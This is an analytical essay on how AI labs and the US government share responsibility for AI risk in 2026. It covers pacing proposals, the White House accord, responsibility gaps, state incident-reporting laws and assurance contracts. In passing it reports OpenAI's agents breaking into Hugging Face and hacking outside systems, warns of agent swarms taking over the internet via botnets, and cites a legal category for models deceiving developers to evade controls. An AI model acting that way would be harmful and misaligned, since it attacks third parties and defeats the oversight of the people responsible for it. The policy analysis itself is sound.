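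Amodei set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

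His plan has three steps, and each needs more parties than the one before:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's | Each lab can do this alone. Anthropic committed to it and asked governments to require it of the others |
| Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The labs together, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult |
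| Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Governments |

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are. He doesn't mean halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

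David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's council of science advisers, replied within days. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two labs to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". But he rejected two things he thought they wanted in return, an exemption from antitrust law and a government approval process. In his view, product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs. He also suggested, in an interview covered by CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic".

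In November Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other four elements voluntarily.

OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. To go past each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what evidence a developer would need to pass the check. OpenAI said it had paused training and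 evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### The White House accord

Between these two rounds of proposals, the White House and the companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the main undertakings. Each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". President Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

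The accord shows how easily people can count one safeguard twice. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. Suppose the labs' existing controls have cut a 20% risk to 10%. An official who treats the accord as a new safeguard and assumes it halves the risk again will estimate 5%. If the companies only continue what they were doing, the risk is still 10%. The outside auditors may lower it somewhat, particularly at a company that had none, so the right figure could be between 5% and 10%.

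On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, describes the result as the accord's first firm dates. Besides hiring its auditor, each company has to form an internal safety team by the end of the year. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, but having one lets the government see which companies are late.

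The accord follows an administration policy of letting AI companies decide most of their own conduct. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised this preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a proposed framework from earlier in 2026 that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws. But the administration hasn't left everything to the labs. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists the removal of regulations, but also work on evaluating models, understanding how they work internally, assessing threats to national security and preventing biological attacks.

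### Fifteen statements, sorted

The table below sorts fifteen statements by who the speaker says should, or should not, act on the risks of advanced AI. Each was made between June 2025 and 5 December 2026 by a lab that signed the accord, its chief executive or employees, or by the White House or its advisers. The table includes at most one statement per speaker per month and leaves out statements that only endorse someone else's plan. None of these criteria depends on which position the speaker takes. The list is incomplete, since labs and officials talk about AI risk constantly.

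"Expects" means the speaker treats someone else as already dealing with the risk or about to do so. "Asks" includes asking a government to compel others. "Undertakes" covers anything the speaker has promised or is already doing. A statement can fit more than one of these categories.

| Statement | Expects others to act | Says others aren't acting | Asks others to act | Undertakes to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
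| Pichai (Google), podcast, June 2025 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Amodei (Anthropic), essay, June 2026 | – | Yes | – | – |
| Lab employees, letter, July 2026 | – | – | Yes | – |
| Amodei, essay, September 2026 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Altman (OpenAI), television interview, September 2026 | – | – | – | Yes |
| Zuckerberg (Meta), White House remarks, September 2026 | – | – | – | Yes |
| Amodei, essay, November 2026 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
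| OpenAI, proposal, November 2026 | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| White House, AI Action Plan, 2025 | – | – | – | Yes |
| White House, policy framework, 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Sacks, reply to the labs, September 2026 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Trump, remarks on the accord, September 2026 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Vice president, remarks, September 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord (joint), September 2026 | – | – | – | Yes |
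| AI task force, deadlines, December 2026 | – | – | Yes | – |

Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

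Seven of the fifteen statements include a commitment, six include a request for somebody else to act, three include an expectation that somebody else will act, and one includes a complaint that others are too slow. The policy framework and the vice president's remarks fit none of the columns because they are mainly about who should not act.

Of the eight lab statements, five include a commitment and four ask for help, but only Pichai's expects others to deal with the risk. Of the six White House statements, two expect others to act and only one makes a commitment. The statements therefore give more support to the half of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about officials trusting the labs than to the half about the industry trusting regulation. The labs mostly say that regulation should come, not that it will. If the labs aren't counting on the government, the government may still be wrong to count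 on them, but only one side is relying on the other.

This could also be a change over time. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, and seven of the eight lab statements date from June 2026 or later. People in the industry may well have said in 2025 that regulation would fix the problem, then stopped saying so after a year without it.

The sample is far too small for precise conclusions. Even if it were random, one statement in eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from below 1% to about 53%. It also isn't random. Amodei made three of the eight lab statements, and five of all fifteen statements date from the day of the accord, when everyone involved had a reason to sound cooperative.

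Some of the sorting is also debatable. Pichai expected all of humanity to respond, which includes Google. Amodei's November essay could count as expecting others to act, because he thinks Anthropic's example puts strong pressure on other labs to match it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But the other labs have nothing to copy unless Anthropic goes first, so this expectation gives Anthropic a reason to do more, and the table leaves that cell blank. Filling it would raise the labs' count from one to two.

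A bigger problem is that labs may not say what they expect of governments. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the lab xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan and signed the accord, but we can't tell from either what he expects the government to do. A lab that privately assumes the government will rescue it has no reason to say so, so the table would miss the labs that are double counting.

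It also leaves out Congress, where Yudkowsky and Soares's adviser found so much disbelief. Not everyone there is waiting for the labs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in 2026 and was arranging a briefing for other senators. It omits foreign governments too, which may divide the work with labs differently. From 9 December, for example, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so someone suing over a defective program doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless.

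### Testing the strongest candidates

President Trump's remarks on 29 September come closest to the government's side of the mistake. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said they understood they had to do it. The same day, he promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. Part 2 holds because the response he praised was the companies' own. Part 1 probably holds too, if the self-policing is why he considers the risk acceptable.

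Part 3 depends on which task Trump had in mind. Relying on the companies for their own audits isn't double counting, since they have promised those audits. But *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". The steps in the accord concern each company's own controls, auditor and board, and don't require companies such as Google and OpenAI to check each other's models. If Trump was counting on the companies to check each other, he was counting on something none of them had agreed to do.

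His remarks can't establish part 4. They are consistent with his regulating less because he trusts the labs, but he gave other reasons for not limiting AI. He said he would never stifle a technology that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and he described a race with China that has no second place. He would probably have resisted limits even if the companies had promised nothing. Showing that he was double counting would require knowing what he would have done without the accord, and his public remarks don't settle that.

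There was already evidence that self-policing could fail. On the day of the signing, Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The labs have still agreed to police themselves, but the report affects how much credit an official should give them for it.

Sacks is a weaker candidate than he looks, because he thought the fears were overblown. He did say that safety was up to the developers and that liability already kept them in check, so he was counting on the labs, the courts and the market. But someone who puts the risk at 2% without any response doesn't need the labs to do much, and may fail part 1. In the same month as his panic remark, people at the labs were openly denying that they had everything under control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,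 put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. An official who had been relying on the labs' competence would have had to take such a statement seriously. Sacks played down the danger instead, which suggests his confidence never depended much on the labs.

Part 4 is also hard to apply to him. He advises the president and can't pass or block laws himself, so he may have little to cut back on.

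Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need government support. Sacks answered that the labs should simply agree among themselves. As long as they disagree, nobody arranges the slowdown. Each has told the other publicly what he won't do, so neither is mistaken about the other's plans, even though each seems to be leaving the job to the other. They disagree about who should take on the burden, which players in a volunteer's dilemma can still do after they've talked.

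Sacks and the labs may both be partly right about the law, because they could be talking about different things. Any lab can decide on its own not to build a dangerous system without breaking antitrust rules. An agreement among competitors to limit how fast they improve their products is more likely to raise an antitrust problem. If Sacks thinks the labs are free to make such an agreement and they think they aren't, he is counting on them to do something they believe they can't legally do. A clear opinion from the antitrust authorities would resolve this.

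Amodei's own statements show even less sign that he counts on governments to reduce the risk. His botnet warning describes what could happen "without the necessary guardrails", so it's close to an estimate of the risk if nobody responds. In November he rejected the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. His 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is less clear, since he didn't say which responses he was assuming. He asks governments to act because he thinks they haven't done enough, and Anthropic has meanwhile gone ahead with embedded evaluators.

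Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If Anthropic is moving faster than it would like, his belief that others won't stop explains this better than hope of a coordinated agreement or confidence in the government does.

His third step, coordination with China, is the most vulnerable to wishful thinking because no lab can supply any of it. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump then played down doing much more: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A lab that lowered its risk estimate because it expected wider cooperation with China would be counting on a US government response that the president had just said he didn't want. Amodei only proposes the cooperation, and there's no sign that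 he counts on it when estimating risk.

OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks could mislead other people more than it misleads OpenAI. The company argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, but it says it paused anyway, so it isn't doing less. An official, however, might read the proposal and conclude that the industry is installing the checks, when nobody has yet agreed on the first limit, who would review the evidence, or who could order a lab to stop.

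### Are the labs' calls for regulation sincere?

Critics of these proposals often call them attempts at regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules, or the body that enforces them, to its own advantage. In September Sacks accused the labs of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability. If government approval protected a lab from lawsuits, it would replace one safeguard with another instead of adding to it. None of the five elements of law that Amodei listed in November would give labs this protection, though the details of a bill could.

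In October Sacks made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His reasoning is sound if the threshold stays fixed. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $20 million now will cost $5 million in four years and $1.25 million in eight, so ever smaller companies would cross the threshold. Anthropic could afford the paperwork more easily than they could. But lawmakers could raise the threshold over time, and Sacks himself allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable if they applied only to companies truly at the frontier.

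Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the labs and wants *more* regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself and to trusting Amodei with so much power. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

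The leading company has a reason to like a slowdown that applies to everyone, since it would stay in front. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes it easier for labs to agree to a slowdown, but a self-interested leader would also want one, so a lab's support doesn't show whether it is sincere.

Steps that a lab takes alone are better evidence. OpenAI's pause in training sets it back if rivals carry on, although the only account of that setback comes from OpenAI. Altman also delayed the company's stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". That was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may cost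 little money, but they can report incidents that the company would rather keep quiet. These actions make it hard to believe that the calls are only self-serving, but the labs' motives could still be mixed, as is probably usual.

A third interpretation is that the labs want somebody to blame. A lab that expects no law can ask for one, carry on as before, and point to the request after an accident. A lab with this motive would prefer vague proposals, or ones with no chance of passing. That description fits OpenAI, whose proposal lacks the numbers needed to restrict the labs, better than Anthropic, which has apparently drafted an actual bill. But a lab also risks little by making a detailed proposal if nobody is going to adopt it, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. How the labs lobby once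 a bill is close to passing will be more informative than anything they've said so far, because a lab that only wanted an excuse would start finding fault with the text.

The government can shift blame in the same way. When Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, he made it easier to hold them responsible for the next disaster. Amodei said on the day of the signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". After a serious accident, the White House could point to the accord, and the labs could point to Congress's failure to pass a law.

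The dispute over motives matters for deciding whose draft of a law to trust, but less for double counting. A sincere lab asks for regulation because it knows the government hasn't provided it. A self-serving lab knows this too and wants to shape any regulation that comes, while a lab looking for an excuse is counting on the government to do nothing. None of them is relaxing because it wrongly believes the government is already handling the problem. Those listening to the labs are the most likely to make that kind of mistake. For example, an official might hear a lab call for strict rules and take it as a sign that the lab already follows them.

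## Making one actor answerable for each response

If one party is clearly answerable for each safeguard, an official is less likely to take a lab's call for strict rules as proof that the lab already follows them. Jiang and Naumov (2025) define this kind of responsibility exactly in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if, knowing what others had already done, it could have prevented the outcome no matter what anyone did afterwards. A decision procedure has a responsibility gap if something can go wrong without anybody being responsible. It has diffusion, which here is a property of the rules rather than a feeling, if two or more parties can be responsible at once.

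In an example they take from Joseph Halpern, two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do:

| | Factory B pollutes | Factory B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory A pollutes** | Fish die | Fish live |
| **Factory A holds back** | Fish live | Fish live |

If both factories pollute, each could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. Making them decide in turn doesn't help. If factory A goes first and pollutes, factory B can still save the fish, but A could have saved them too. In general, if responsibility is diffused when everyone acts at once, having them act in turn can't remove the diffusion. A lab and a government that could each stop a dangerous release are in the same position as the factories.

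One way to end diffusion is to let a single party decide, which Jiang and Naumov call a dictatorship. Suppose only A's choice affects the fish. If they die, A alone is responsible, but B can no longer save them. If each factory holds back 80% of the time, independently, the fish die 4% of the time under the original rules and 20% of the time when only A matters. A would have to hold back 96% of the time to bring the risk back down to 4%.

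A responsibility gap needs a different remedy. In many US states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible by this definition, because neither could have prevented the execution alone. Protecting a model from the most capable spies also takes both a lab and a government, so declaring the lab answerable wouldn't enable it to do so alone.

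Changing the order of decisions is sometimes enough to make one actor answerable. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a man and a woman in matching colours. If all three choose costumes separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. Similarly, a lab could have one executive decide whether to release a model after several teams have each tested part of it. The executive can always cancel the release, while no single team could have guaranteed that the model was safe.

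Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a large procedure for gaps or diffusion is computationally very hard, even if everyone acts only once in a fixed order. This matters little for a lab and a government with two options each, because there are only four combinations of choices to check.

### Does naming one person make action more likely?

Experiments suggest that making one person responsible for responding makes that person more likely to act, at least for individuals and simple tasks. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the radio's owner had asked a nearby sunbather to watch it, 95% of sunbathers tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when the owner had only asked for a light.

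In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister and colleagues (1988) made some participants the leaders of groups that talked over an intercom. When another member seemed to be choking, about 80% of the leaders went to help, compared with 35% of the other participants. In *Bystander Intervention in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Markey (2000) asked for help in 400 online chat groups. Larger groups took longer to answer a general request, but the delay almost disappeared when the request named one member.

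The sunbathers in Moriarty's experiment had also agreed to watch the radio, so the promise may have mattered as much as being singled out. These experiments also don't show whether everyone else does less once somebody is in charge. At the rates in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, the chance that at least one of five independent witnesses would report in time was 84%. If one witness were named and the other four then did nothing, the victim would be better off if the named witness's chance of reporting in time rose to 95%, but slightly worse off if it rose only to 80%.

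### Keeping a backup

Making one actor answerable doesn't have to remove useful backup. The government can give the lab the first duty to act and still keep its own power to stop a release. Suppose the lab must respond by a deadline, and an official must step in if it doesn't. If the lab responds on time in 95% of cases and the official steps in for 80% of the rest, nobody responds in 1% of cases, compared with 5% if the lab has no backup.

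The lab may relax because the official is there, which is the shirking that Sagan feared among guards. In this example, the lab's response rate would have to fall from 95% to 75% before the backup stopped being worthwhile.

Jiang and Naumov's definition would still count this arrangement as diffusion, because the lab and the official can each prevent the harm. Ruling out diffusion in this sense is stricter than necessary here, because the definition depends only on what each party could have done, while a deadline also settles who has to act now. But the official needs to find out when the lab misses the deadline, or each will again have to guess whether the other will act.

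### Asking forecasters for the risk with and without a response

Forecasters can easily expose a false belief about what others will do by giving three figures instead of one. These are the chance of a named response, the risk if it happens and the risk if it doesn't. The response should be specific, such as "the US government delays this model's release by at least a month" rather than "society responds". A lab that puts the chance of that delay at 80% can then ask the government whether anyone there is planning it.

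The forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues shows that people can answer such questions, but also that they tend to treat a law as evidence of how dangerous AI has become. This can make a useful law look harmful. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that a law would halve the risk in either case:

| | Chance of the law | Risk without it | Risk with it |
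|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous world | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Safer world | 20% | 4% | 2% |

If the law passes, the world is probably the dangerous one, and the risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. If it doesn't pass, the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%. A forecaster who correctly reported both figures would seem to be saying that the law adds about five percentage points of risk.

It would be better to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. The result of the toss is not evidence about the world, so the correct answers become 22% without the law and 11% with it. Forecasters may not be able to follow that instruction, because they would have to stop treating the law's passage as evidence, as they normally do.

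Even perfect answers would correct only false beliefs. A free rider can read that the risk will be 22% if it doesn't help and still leave the work of reducing it to others. Forecasts that show how much rivals' behaviour matters give some help to a lab that is afraid to act alone, but it still can't be sure what those rivals will do.

### Listing the responses that a risk report relies on

A regulator could also require each risk report to list every outside response it relies on, who would supply it, whether that party has agreed, and what the risk would be without it. In the original worked example, the lab would have to write that it relies on the government to respond, that the government hasn't agreed to do so, and that the risk without that response is 20%. The government's report would have a matching entry for the lab, so anyone who compared the two lists would see that each party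 was counting on the other.

Some of the necessary paperwork already exists. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it documents why it considers the risks from a model acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. A list of responses would add a named actor and an agreement for each condition that depends on somebody else.

Making one actor answerable for each response would also force labs to define vague phrases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on "the broader risk landscape". That phrase could mean that rivals' models are just as dangerous, that governments are prepared, or both.

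The agreements on the list have to be exact, as OpenAI's recent experience with outside evaluators shows. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Two months later, the company began a pilot with four respected groups, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. An official who wrote "employee-level access, agreed" in September would have needed to correct the entry in November.

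Evaluators inside a lab could check the list if they knew whom to tell about a false entry. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating a problem. Without such procedures, everyone might expect someone else to deal with an evaluator's finding.

The main weakness of a list is that its author decides what goes on it. Nearly every estimate relies on the police, the courts and the electricity supply, so a complete list would be useless. A lab could also bury the important entries among trivial ones. A sensible rule would be to include only responses whose absence would push the risk above the lab's own limit. Like conditional forecasts, the list corrects false beliefs. It doesn't stop free riding, because a lab can honestly write "not agreed" and go ahead anyway, though it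 may find that embarrassing.

### Putting the duty in law

Laws can change the consequences a lab faces for doing nothing. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the details differ. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the reporting rules in California's SB 53. The New York and Illinois rules below come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU's AI Act requires developers to report without undue delay, but the specific deadlines come from its voluntary code of practice.

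| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
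| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Summaries of risk from the lab's internal use of its models | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | No such schedule |
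| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, though the code normally expects outside evaluators |

These laws settle who has to tell the government first, which was the problem with Meltdown and Spectre. A lab in New York can't excuse its silence by saying it thought a rival or a researcher had already told the state. New York and Illinois also make each large developer name one person to answer official questions and two backups.

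The duty to report covers less than it seems to, however. New York and Illinois list four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If thieves copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the lab generally wouldn't have to tell either state, but the EU code would require it to report the theft within five days. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it to either state only if it fitted the fourth category.

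The laws also deal more with reporting than with reducing the risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for safety disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. All three states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes the framework more reliable but also gives the developer a reason to promise little.

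A law that binds every lab addresses both free riding and the fear of acting alone, since a lab that obeys knows its rivals must obey too. But the penalties in New York and Illinois are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer counts as large under these laws only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so a first fine is always less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

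### When everyone relies on the law

A legal duty can itself become something that everyone else relies on. A lab that operates in California, New York, Illinois and the EU might have to send the same incident report to five bodies, two of them in Illinois. Officials in New York and Illinois must review the reports they receive, but can choose whether to pass them to the federal government. The text of SB 53 at CounselStack gives California's officials the same choice. Officials in each state could reasonably assume that another state had warned the federal government, much as the chipmakers assumed that Google's security team already knew about the flaws. Naming one office to pass on reports and confirm that it had done so would fix this easily.

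All three states can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. As a partial safeguard, New York requires a developer that uses this option to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it informs the federal authorities. The Illinois law has no matching clause, so Illinois could be relying on federal officials to share what they learn.

People may trust audits in the same way. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law's transparency rules, including its own framework, and examines its internal controls. A lab could pass by following a weak framework, so a clean audit wouldn't show an investor that the lab's models were safe. The Illinois audits also don't start until 2028.

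New York's law tries to stop people from treating it as a substitute for other safeguards by adding its duties to those in other laws. It makes a large developer answerable for its reports and its framework. But it leaves the developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible for a disaster, so the parties can still blame each other.

This objection is a good reason to specify exactly what a legal duty covers, but it doesn't justify having no duty. Without the law, outsiders would still rely on labs to report incidents, and would have less justification for doing so.

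### Pledges that bind once enough others join

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only when enough parties have signed it. Suppose that each of five labs would lose 3 units by pausing, and that each pause reduces the danger by an amount worth 1 unit to every lab, including the one that pauses:

| Labs that pause | Result for each lab that pauses | Result for each lab that doesn't |
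|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | +4 |
| 5 | +2 | – |

Without a contract, no lab pauses, because a lab that pauses always loses 3 and gets back only 1. Suppose the labs write a contract that binds nobody until all five have signed. A lab that signs risks nothing, since it never has to pause alone. It also can't free ride, because if it refuses to sign, nobody has to pause and it gets 0 instead of 2.

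But the contract fails if even one lab refuses to sign. If each lab has an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 59%. A contract that needed four signatures would have a 92% chance of taking effect, but it would bring back free riding, because a lab that stayed out while the other four paused would get 4 units instead of 2.

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested these two motives separately. They gave each member of a seven-person group $5, and everyone in the group received a $10 bonus if enough members gave up their $5. About half contributed. Promising to refund contributors if too few others joined removed the fear of acting alone, but raised the share only to around 60%. When the rules instead removed the advantage of not contributing if the group succeeded, more than 85% contributed. If labs behave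 similarly, an assurance contract will do much more good when it also makes staying out unprofitable.

Treaties have used both designs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some still haven't. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed ratification by only eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It took effect in 1989 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

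A contract between labs could have the same effect if governments bought AI services only from those that had signed. Anthropic's promises about its competitors leave open who goes first. A contract would settle that, because every signatory would start on the same day. But somebody would still have to verify that each lab had paused, and antitrust law might be an obstacle.

An assurance contract mainly addresses the fear of acting alone, and it can create a false belief of its own before every lab has signed. If four labs have signed a five-lab contract, each can truthfully announce that it has pledged to pause, but none has to pause until the fifth lab signs.
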